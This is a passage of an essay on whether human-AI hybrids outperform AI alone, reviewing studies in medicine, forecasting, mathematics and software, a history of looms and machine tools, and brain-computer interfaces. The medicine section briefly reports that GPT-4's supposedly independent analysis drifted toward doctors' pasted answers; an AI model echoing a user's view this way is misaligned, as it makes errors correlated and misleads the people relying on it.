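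The loss didn't fade in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies. This update is the source of the 0.35 loss mentioned earlier. Its confidence interval, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the 2024 one, so the loss hasn't clearly grown either. Leaving out eight unusual experiments of the 54 shrinks the loss to 0.20. The 2024 paper had recommended generative AI for creative tasks as an especially promising place to look for synergy, so a negative average for generative AI is disappointing. But the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and publication takes long enough that many of the models tested are out of date.

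One reason for this persistence is that people seldom change their minds when they should. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, recognising deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

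In 100 typical cases, the AI correctly contradicts the person in 21 and wrongly contradicts them in 13. The person ends up right in about seven of the 21 and ten of the 13, or about 17 in all. Someone who always followed the AI would be right in 21. Rejecting the AI's advice keeps about ten answers right but leaves about 14 wrong, so it fails the override condition even though people reject most of the bad advice.

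Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which nobody has to evaluate advice. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. This beat ordinary advice by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time and against a wrong one 47% of the time, or about 21 right answers in the same 34 disagreements. So on average two people and an AI did about as well as the AI alone, and the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

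A formula can also choose between human and machine answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini questions on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to whether somebody in a transcript was being deceptive. The model got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of the participants got 49.9%. The participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either side had it would have scored about 78%. A rule that compared their confidence scored 69.3%, less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the rule couldn't identify which questions to hand to the participants.

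Next the researchers took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But they gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and did not improve significantly on questions where the model was wrong.

Earlier experiments with language models had looked more promising. In 2022 Bowman and co-authors reported that people who talked with a model answered difficult questions better than either the model or unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They think some of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This is real synergy, but it lasts only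 as long as people know things the model doesn't.

### Medicine

Doctors are a better test than online volunteers because they have years of training. In a trial by Goh and co-authors, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such research, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

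The trial didn't test why the doctors' answers benefited so little from the model's ability. Perhaps the doctors gave the model too little information. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* describes an analysis of chat logs from two trials. Some doctors pasted in the entire case, some pasted parts or wrote a summary, and others typed short queries as they would into a search engine. None of these groups scored higher than the rest.

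A better-designed partnership closed most of the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and comment on any disagreements. Of the 70 doctors who took part, those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the model and 82% afterwards, while those who used it from the start scored 85%. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. The model's score is based on only 30 answers and wasn't significantly higher than the hybrids' scores.

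So the doctors still added nothing measurable to the model's performance, and they may have made it worse. In the transcripts, when doctors pasted in their own answers, the model's supposedly independent analysis seemed to drift towards those answers. This would make the doctors' and the model's mistakes more alike.

Results also vary with the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria by June 2025. In the studies that compared doctors alone, the model alone and the two together, doctors with the model did not always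 beat the model alone.

Doctors can trust a program too little or too much. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and co-authors in which radiologists discounted a program's predictions even when the predictions were right. The dermatology doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) mostly trusted the program too much. After they saw its answer and sources, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. Keeping those 23 would have raised their accuracy another three points.

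The strongest evidence for synergy in medicine comes from a study in which doctors and models worked separately. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 2,133 written cases for which doctors had already submitted over 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses to an online platform. A formula then combined the doctors' and models' lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top and to sources that had been more accurate on other cases.

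Mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only models. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, but adding doctors to the group still improved its diagnoses. Individual models left the correct diagnosis out of their five suggestions in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor listed it in roughly a third of those cases.

This result fits the argument from different mistakes, and nobody had to judge advice to get it. The best of those models, which date from 2023 and 2024, missed 34% of the diagnoses. A doctor listed 30% of the missed ones, so a doctor could add the right diagnosis in at most about ten cases in 100. A better model would miss fewer diagnoses, and those it missed would probably be harder for doctors too.

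Breast cancer screening has better evidence from real patients, but that evidence compares radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, not with AI alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk. The software also advised the radiologists.

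The trial had no group in which the software alone decided whom to call back, so it shows augmentation but can't show synergy. The software also replaced some human work. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports interim results in which reading workload fell by 44%. It also describes another Swedish study, in which one radiologist and a program found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. Hospitals can use that result to drop the second radiologist, but it doesn't show how much the first one adds to the program.

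### Forecasting

Experience and intuition might count for more in forecasting than in medicine, because a doctor's mistake may come from missing a known fact, while nobody yet knows next month's outcome. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this with 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise.

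The forecasters compared the projects in pairs. The researchers turned the answers into rankings and scored each ranking on how well it matched the money raised, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best of three investors with business degrees scored 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19. Gemini put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, and the best investor about 60%.

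Adding the best investor's ranking to the best model's gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Adding a second model instead gave 0.77, though that gain was too small to rule out chance.

Combining the investor's ranking with the model's would hardly have beaten the model alone, even with better weights than the equal ones used. The model's ranking scored 0.74, the investor's 0.45 and their average 0.67, which implies that the two rankings correlated with each other at about 0.58. At that correlation, even the best possible weights, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the model's score by less than 0.001, because nearly everything useful in the investor's ranking was already in the model's. An investor with the same score but a ranking unrelated to the model's could have raised the result to about 0.87.

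The managers did much better at finding the few big successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with only 50% for the best investor's five. Several models also exceeded 83%, so the managers didn't clearly beat the machines even at this task. But a venture fund earns most of its money from a few successes, so the overall ranking can hide the human knowledge that the fund would value most.

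These forecasts were combined after they had been made. An investor who discussed the projects with the model might have contributed more, such as by asking about a supplier it had overlooked. She might also have become too confident in it. In one of Recchia and colleagues' studies, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### Software and AI research

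A programming project can take weeks and usually has many parts, so people and machines can divide the work in more ways than a doctor and a program can divide a diagnosis. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

This is good evidence that hybrids still do most of the work at one of the leading AI companies, but weaker evidence about how much the people improve the code, because a programmer who redesigns a feature and one who tells the AI which of two files to edit both count as having steered or contributed. To find out what the people add, the company would have to let the AI finish some of the same changes alone and compare the results, including bugs that turn up months later.

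Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested a more specific skill, choosing which experiments to run, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent carried out the experiments whether a person or a model had chosen them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task.

Not long before, people were clearly ahead on long research tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index in which AI agents outscored human experts about four to one when both had two hours, but the experts outscored the agents two to one when both had 32. At that point, a sensible hybrid would have had the machine do short jobs and the person direct the project. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that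 rate, the models would have matched the best experts around mid-2026.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. In *TasteVal*, the researchers set the tasks and the model chose experiments within them. Much of a programmer's steering is saying what the software should do, which depends on what its users want. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes a similar division when it lists recognising which questions are important, "rather than merely tractable", among the things human scientists still do better. The paper offers this as an expert's opinion, without experimental support.

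But *TasteVal* weakens one argument for lasting hybrids. Jones expected people to keep the job of choosing which hypothesis to test, among others, and judgment about experiments seemed to come only from years in a laboratory. If a model has better judgment, the expert's role shifts from choosing experiments to choosing tasks. A contest between an expert and the model can't show whether they would choose better together, so that question is still open.

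### Mathematics

Mathematicians can check an answer more reliably than doctors or investors can, which changes the risks of adding a human partner. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

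People contributed nothing after writing the prompts, so most of these results came from a pure machine system. This is stronger evidence than anything in the medical trials, where the machine scored best on cases that doctors had already solved.

In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) says that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. People had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents turned that argument into a form that a program could verify step by step.

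The new results needed little more than a prompt, while a person supervised the job with a known answer, probably because it was so large. One might have expected people to supply the new ideas and machines to do the routine checking by themselves. But a long project can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with mathematical insight, as when two agents define the same object differently and their halves of the proof don't fit together. If so, the researcher was useful as a manager. Nobody has reported what the same agents would have done without one, however, so how much the researcher added is unknown.

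The model made no reported progress on more than 90% of OpenAI's problems, so a mathematician could help by suggesting an approach to each of them. A bad suggestion in medicine can replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, but in mathematics a proof checker such as Lean rejects proofs that don't work, so a bad suggestion wastes only the mathematician's time and some computing. The never-worse argument is therefore nearly true in mathematics.

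This protection isn't complete. Only about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. Proof checking also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth proving. But it lets a hybrid recognise when its weaker partner is right, which most of the other hybrids failed to do. A mathematician who has one good idea in 1,000 can help a much better machine if checking the other 999 takes little effort.

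### When the machine pulls ahead

The 2024 figures compare different tasks, so the meta-analyses don't show that people stop helping as soon as a machine outperforms them. Some of the losses with stronger machines came from tasks that people are bad at, such as spotting fake reviews. People who are good at a task, such as birdwatchers identifying birds, don't get worse at it when a program improves.

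If we assume again that people's and programs' mistakes were unrelated in both experiments, exactly one partner was right about roughly 36% of the birds, and people chose the right answer in about 86% of those cases. When exactly one partner was right about a review, people chose correctly only about 60% of the time, while always following the program would have given 69%. If the birdwatchers kept their 86% while the program improved, they would still help until it was about 96% accurate, far above their own 81%. If it reached 99%, the joint answers would be about two points less accurate than the program's alone.

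So hybrids can stay competitive even after the machine overtakes the person, and how long they do depends on how well people judge who is right when they and the machine disagree. The experiments give little reason to expect most people to do this as well as the birdwatchers did. When the person and the machine have the same information and the person makes the final decision, the pair usually does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Combining their independent judgments by formula has sometimes worked better.

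The pattern is a much weaker guide to cases where people know something the machine doesn't. Csaszar and colleagues gave investors and models identical descriptions of each project, and the medical trials gave doctors and models the same written cases. This made the comparisons fair but excluded the human contribution that seemed most likely to last, which is gathering the information in the first place. Before GPT-4 could score 92%, somebody had to examine the patient, decide that her hesitation about a question mattered and write it down. An experiment that sent the doctor to the bedside and gave the program only the existing records could favour the hybrid, at least until the program could question the patient itself.

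## Industrial automation: when the worker stays in the process and when not

Manufacturers can change both the product and the way workers make it, whereas doctors have to diagnose patients as they come. A machine can therefore replace a factory worker without matching the worker's skill, if a redesigned process no longer needs that skill. Factory owners also usually care more about cost and reliability than about the best possible result, so a machine can replace workers even if its cloth is slightly worse, as long as the cloth is much cheaper.

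Licklider used "mechanically extended man", a phrase from an earlier writer, for an operator who supplies the initiative and judges the result while the machine extends the arm or the eye. A carpenter with an electric drill is an example. Licklider contrasted this with humanly extended machines, which keep people only for what engineers could not automate. A shop assistant who steps in when a self-service till can't read a barcode is part of such a machine.

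The history of early looms and lathes is useful here because it shows when employers kept human skill in a process and when they designed it out. These machines contained no artificial intelligence, so a weaver at a loom was not a hybrid mind.

### Weaving

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 machines had cut this to 300 hours (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). Weavers still worked by hand, so weaving now limited how much cloth could be made. The number of weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, and for about 20 years from the late 1790s they generally earned more than building labourers.

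Hand looms improved as well. The dandy loom, which William Radcliffe and his assistant Thomas Johnson developed in Stockport around 1802, wound the finished cloth automatically, so the weaver stopped less often. At about the same time, William Horrocks built the first profitable power loom, also in Stockport.

Horrocks's loom was slower than a person. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, compares the two by how often the shuttle crossed the cloth, counting stoppages. A good hand weaver averaged 65 crossings a minute and Horrocks's loom only 35. It paid for three reasons:

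- Factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a hand weaver spent about nine and a half hours at work.
- Women operated it for less than hand weavers earned.
- Johnson had also invented a dressing machine, which coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they reached the loom. This job had taken up much of the weaver's time. Without it, one weaver and an assistant could run two looms.

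Two looms, each making 35 crossings a minute for 13 hours, made about 55,000 crossings a day. The hand weaver made about 37,000. The factory produced more even though each loom was slower than the weaver, largely by moving one step of the weaver's job to another machine.

The weavers' high pay also helped bring in the machine that replaced them. Allen estimates that at the cloth prices of 1800–14, a power loom needed 36 to 38 crossings a minute to earn investors a normal return. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64, a speed it didn't reach until around 1820. These figures depend on reconstructed costs, but evidence from Irish linen supports the argument. Power looms could weave linen with minor changes, yet in the 1840s Ulster weavers still made it by hand because their labour was cheap. The Famine then reduced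 the workforce, wages rose, and in the 1850s manufacturers brought in power looms.

Allen's loom speeds and Acemoglu and Johnson's employment figures together show how long the hand weavers held on:

| Around | Power loom, crossings per minute | Hand-loom cotton weavers |
|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 35 | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 65 | 240,000 |
| 1835 | 100 | 188,000 |
| 1847 | 130 | 53,000 |
| 1862 | 200 | 3,000 |

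Employment is a poor guide to when hand weaving stopped being competitive. The number of hand weavers held steady until 1831, but their average weekly pay had already fallen from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. They stayed in work by accepting lower pay, and many had no other work available.

The size of the power loom's advantage is uncertain. Acemoglu and Johnson cite an estimate that by the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could make up to 15 times as much cloth as a hand weaver. Allen's figures for speeds and working hours imply a factor of about three.

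According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history of the period, hand weaving lasted longer in cloths that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion. It also lasted longer in cheap goods whose weavers earned so little that replacing them with machines saved almost nothing.

The cotton industry kept employing people after it stopped using hand weavers. Its factories employed 126,000 people in 1820 and 452,000 in 1862, an increase larger than the total number of hand-weaving jobs lost. Many of the new workers watched machines and mended broken threads, which is close to what Licklider meant by a "humanly extended machine".

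### Machine tools

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. In the early 20th century, skilled machinists guided them with cranks and levers and judged the cut by touch, sound and sight. Factories used them mostly for small batches of many different parts, so any automation had to keep them versatile. The historian David Noble describes two solutions in *Social choice in machine design* (1979).

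General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then replayed the tape to make identical parts. Noble calls this a "multiplier of skill". Acemoglu and Johnson quote a similar description of the spinning jenny, which multiplied human hands, while the rival water-frame replaced human skill.

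The other solution, numerical control, started from the engineer's drawing. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so nobody had to make the first part by hand. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

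Numerical control won, and record-playback hardly reached the market. Noble argues that managers' wish for control was an important reason. A machinist who sets the machine's speed can also hold back output, and General Electric began its automation project soon after the biggest strike in its history. One person at a record-playback demonstration asked for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". The Air Force also spent at least $62 million on numerical control by 1959 and paid to put more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. With that much support, numerical control could have won even if it wasn't the cheaper method.

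Noble himself gives the best objection to this political reading. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which required a machine that moved along four or five axes. Neither a machinist nor a recording of one could make these parts to specification. Numerical control also promised to save more than recording would on the templates and clamps that guided conventional machines. A program is also easier to revise than a recording. To move a hole by two millimetres, a programmer can change a number, while a machinist may have to make a new recording.

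Adoption was also much slower than one would expect if control over workers had been the main concern. *Control of machine tools* (2014) reports that numerical control spread very slowly in the United States and dates the major advance to the early 1970s, when a small computer replaced most of the special circuits. By Noble's figure, fewer than 2% of American machine tools used numerical control even in 1979. Presumably many managers wanted more control over their machinists but were unwilling to pay what the equipment cost.

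I think Noble is probably right that politics affected which method was funded. But record-playback also had a technical limit. It could cheaply repeat a machinist's best work, but it couldn't make a part that the machinist couldn't make.

Numerically controlled machine tools also needed skilled operators. Drills wandered, cutters wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so somebody had to keep adjusting the machine. Firms that had put unskilled people on the new machines soon found this was a mistake. Operators often ran the machines at 70% or 80% of the programmed speed, and managers who locked the speed controls had trouble getting usable parts. The machinist had become part of a humanly extended machine but was still indispensable.

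How much operators could contribute depended on their employer as well as the machine. Noble found that a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, did not let operators edit programs, so a fault on the night shift could leave a machine idle until morning. At a weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators of the same types of machine routinely changed programs, and a programmer approved their changes. Noble thought the Lynn system led to worse parts and more lost time, but he gives no measurements, and Kongsberg had an unusually strong union and trained all its operators in programming.

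### Horses and the cost of upkeep

Gregory Clark wrote about British working horses, which lost their work even though a horse could pull as much in 1924 as in 1901. Suppose a horse's hauling earned 20 shillings a week and its keep cost 15. If lorries then halved the price of haulage, the horse would haul as much as before but lose its owner five shillings a week.

Hand weavers came close to the same position. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and had about 47 left for food, clothing and other needs after costs such as loom repairs and rent. By 1833 such a family could earn 12 shillings and had less than eight left. The weavers could still make cloth, but the work barely covered their living costs.

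The comparison between workers and horses fails when it is extended from one job to people in general. A horse that hauled goods had few other jobs available, while a weaver's children could work in a mill or on the railways. Owners could stop breeding horses when haulage became cheap. Unlike horses, people own property, buy what other people make and vote for laws that protect their work.

None of this helps the case for hybrids, however. A machinist who leaves for a better job as a teacher does not end up without work, as the horse did, but the factory still runs without a machinist.

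### When people replaced robots

Employers can also automate too early. Tesla planned to build its Model 3 on a highly automated line and to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. In early April 2018 it was making about 2,000 a week. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said robots had slowed production in some places and Tesla had torn out a complex network of conveyor belts. He called the excessive automation his own mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 in the last week of June, after adding an assembly line in a tent, where workers did more of the work by hand.

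Tesla changed many things at once, so its recovery doesn't show how much the people contributed. It also kept its robots for jobs such as welding. But the episode shows that people can adapt to a badly planned process faster than engineers can repair the robots.

Musk has described one of the failed robots, which was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs but couldn't reliably pick up the fluffy material. Engineers eventually tested whether the mats made the car quieter, found no difference and dropped them, so neither a robot nor a person had to do the job.

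In 2016, Mercedes-Benz replaced some large robots at its plant in Sindelfingen, Germany, with people, some of whom worked with smaller, more flexible robots. The S-Class came with so many options that reprogramming the large robots took too long.

Experiments on people and robots working side by side have found gains, but these don't prove synergy. In 2011 the roboticist Julie Shah and co-authors had people assemble structures from building blocks with a robot. People spent 85% less time idle when the robot planned its actions around them than when they had to command it step by step, though less idle time doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. In a later experiment by Lasota and Shah, teams finished about 6% faster when the robot avoided the space its partner was about to use. Both experiments compared ways of controlling a robot, without testing whether the robot could have done the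 whole job alone.

### Factories that run unattended

Some factories have run for long periods without people on the floor. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots since 2001, leaving them unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. People still design the products, arrange supplies and maintain the equipment between unattended runs.

Other plants that look almost empty have more staff than their reputation suggests. In 2012 The New York Times described a Philips factory in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers around the clock. The factory still had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China. In the 1970s Noble visited four American plants with early automated production systems and found that the systems were often out of action and depended heavily on skilled computer operators, attendants and maintenance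 workers.

FANUC and Philips make large numbers of similar products, so their engineers can spend months perfecting one movement and then use it millions of times. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether a repair shop could do the same, since the next machine to arrive there may have a fault that nobody in the shop has seen.

### A humanoid robot at 96%

General-purpose robots could change this by handling more varied work without a new design for each job. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model for controlling such robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and in Sindelfingen, where people had replaced robots ten years earlier.

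The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). It filled gaps in the trays on its own and succeeded 96% of the time. One model kept track of the whole job while another moved the arms and hands. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the speed of the line.

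Whether 96% is good enough depends on those missing details. Suppose a line builds one car a minute, and the robot prepares one tray for each car. If 4% of trays are wrong, the line gets about 19 bad trays in an eight-hour shift. To average no more than one, the robot would have to get about 99.8% of trays right. If the 96% refers to single brackets instead, and a tray holds ten, only about two-thirds of the trays would be right.

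Failures add up across the many steps of a production line. If a car passes through 100 stations that each work 99.9% of the time, about one car in ten will meet a failure. At 96% per station, fewer than one car in 50 would get through without a failure. Factories reduce the effect of these failures by keeping spare trays and having people correct mistakes before they stop the line.

So a hybrid could use this robot before an unattended line could. If a person needs two minutes to correct a bad tray, one person could correct the mistakes of at most 12 robots that each fill a tray a minute. If the robots filled 99.8% of trays correctly, the same person could in principle cover 250. The factory would still need people for this job, but very few. This assumes that the robots can detect their own failures. If somebody has to inspect every tray, one person can cover far fewer robots.

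Gaining the last few percentage points may take longer than reaching 96%. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects closing the remaining gap to be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and the ability to do many. Robots that do one thing well were enough for Philips, but a general-purpose robot has to do many things well to replace a person.

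Progress is fast, however. In July 2026, DeepMind's previous model, using simple grippers, succeeded in 78.9% of attempts at a varied kitting task, which also involves collecting the parts for a job. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that with five-fingered hands, its success rates on five household tasks ranged from 32% to 92%. The Mercedes task was different and probably narrower, so these figures don't form a trend. But Apptronik's chief executive said the models improved a lot after only a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when moved to the factory.

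### What keeps a person in the process

Variety and small batches protect workers because somebody has to set up a machine for each new job. If setting up costs F, and making one item costs h by hand and m by machine, automation pays only when a batch contains more than

F / (h − m)

items. With a set-up cost of $2,000 and costs of $30 by hand and $10 by machine, that is 100 items. A workshop that makes 40 of each part should keep its machinist.

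This protection depends on set-up remaining expensive. If a robot can learn the job from a spoken instruction and set-up falls to $200, automation saves money on batches of more than ten items. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that narrow AI systems often need major changes or a complete redesign for each new task, so a system that could learn new tasks without them would make replacing people much cheaper. Small batches and changing fashions kept some hand weavers in work for longer, but they will probably protect workers less against general-purpose robots.

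Rare faults are harder to automate. Licklider noted that when a computer of his day met a situation its programmer had not foreseen, the whole process stopped. Modern robots can respond to many situations that nobody programmed them for, but engineers still can't easily test a response to a fault that occurs once in five years. So even a nearly automatic plant needs a few people on call, and they get little practice at the work they have to take over.

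Lijo's model of checking implies that the hybrid period also lasts longer when errors do more damage. Suppose a person needs ten seconds to check a tray for a wrong bracket and a minute to replace one, while a missed one wastes ten minutes on the line. Checking saves time overall if more than about 1.9% of trays are wrong, so it is worthwhile for a robot that gets 96% of trays right but not for one that gets 99% right. If a missed bracket led to a recall that took 1,000 minutes of work per car, checking would save time until the error rate fell to about 0.02%.

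A manufacturer can shorten the hybrid period by changing the product. It can offer fewer options, so that batches grow, or put sensors where faults tend to start. It can also shape each bracket to fit only in the right place, so nobody has to check the trays for a wrong one.

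## Whether a direct link to the brain would change the result

The chess players, doctors and investors in the earlier evidence all worked with machines through screens and keyboards. Some AI developers think this narrow channel holds hybrids back. If they are right, those results are a poor guide to how people with a direct link to the brain would perform, and such a link might let people keep up with machines for much longer.

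### The case for a wider channel

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build such a link. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his reason: "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per second. Musk thought people with enough of it could be "symbiotic with AI", which is close to what Licklider wanted in 1960.

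People in Silicon Valley call the joining of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge", according to Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of Noland Arbaugh. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "the merge has already started", citing phones, social media and search engines as examples. He is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, which hopes eventually to combine biological intelligence with AI, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). OpenAI, which invested in the company, argues in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that technology becomes more powerful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent".

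The blog post *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* argues that a fairly simple program could translate between brains and large neural networks, because both represent what they perceive as patterns of activity across many units. A direct link could transmit the pattern itself instead of compressing a thought into a slow string of words. The post calls reading and writing bandwidth "the key and only fundamental bottleneck" and concludes that people must merge with AI to compete with it. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging with machines among the more promising medium-term responses to the risks of advanced AI.

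The argument for a direct link works only if the existing channel between brain and machine is narrow and the brain has more to send than the fingers can carry, or can use more than the eyes deliver. The extra information must also improve the joint result.

### Four costs of including a person

A person can hold a hybrid back in four ways, and a better link mainly helps with one of them:

| Cost | Example in chess | Effect of a perfect link |
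|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Entering moves and reading the program's replies | Removes most of it |
| The brain's own speed | Working out what a position needs | None |
| Errors of judgement | Overruling a correct move | Little |
| Upkeep | Pay, sleep and years of training | Adds surgery and maintenance |

Chess gives a rough idea of how long it takes to pass information between a person and a machine. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about five bits of information. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) A player with a mouse can enter the move in about a second. Entering 20 other moves to explore with her program would take perhaps 20 of the 75 seconds that players had for each move in a freestyle game. A direct link would have let her spend those 20 seconds thinking.

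A direct link to the brain would have given a correspondence chess player almost no help, because she had days for each move. Yet the human advantage faded in correspondence chess too, around 2021, so slow input to the computer can't explain the decline.

The link would also have done little for Erdogan Günes, who didn't think to look for a winning queen check that he could have entered in a second. It might have helped the teams that lost points by entering the wrong move, if using the implant led to fewer input errors than using a mouse.

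Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. Pasting a whole case into GPT-4 is much faster than typing it, but doctors who did this didn't score higher than the rest. The reviewer who made a 99.9% accurate machine less accurate did so by replacing its correct answers, and an implant could let her make the same replacements sooner.

### Ten bits per second

The brain's own speed sets a limit on how useful a wider channel can be. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a fast typist who copies 120 words of English a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. So the typist's rate is

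2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The typist relies on English being predictable and slows down sharply when copying random characters.

They collected similar figures for other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
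| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The Rubik's cube is a good test of whether these rates only measure slow fingers and tongues, because a blindfolded solver has to take in the whole cube before making a move. One record-holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Meister concludes in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that neither the fingers nor the voice box tightly limits the rate.

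However, the figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Estimates put listening at 13 and speaking at 39, even though people listen at the same speed as others speak. Most of that difference comes from how the estimates treat predictable words. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, prefers a range of 10 to 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

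The estimate also leaves out unconscious control of the body. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (Zimmer 2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for a hybrid making a diagnosis or writing a business plan.

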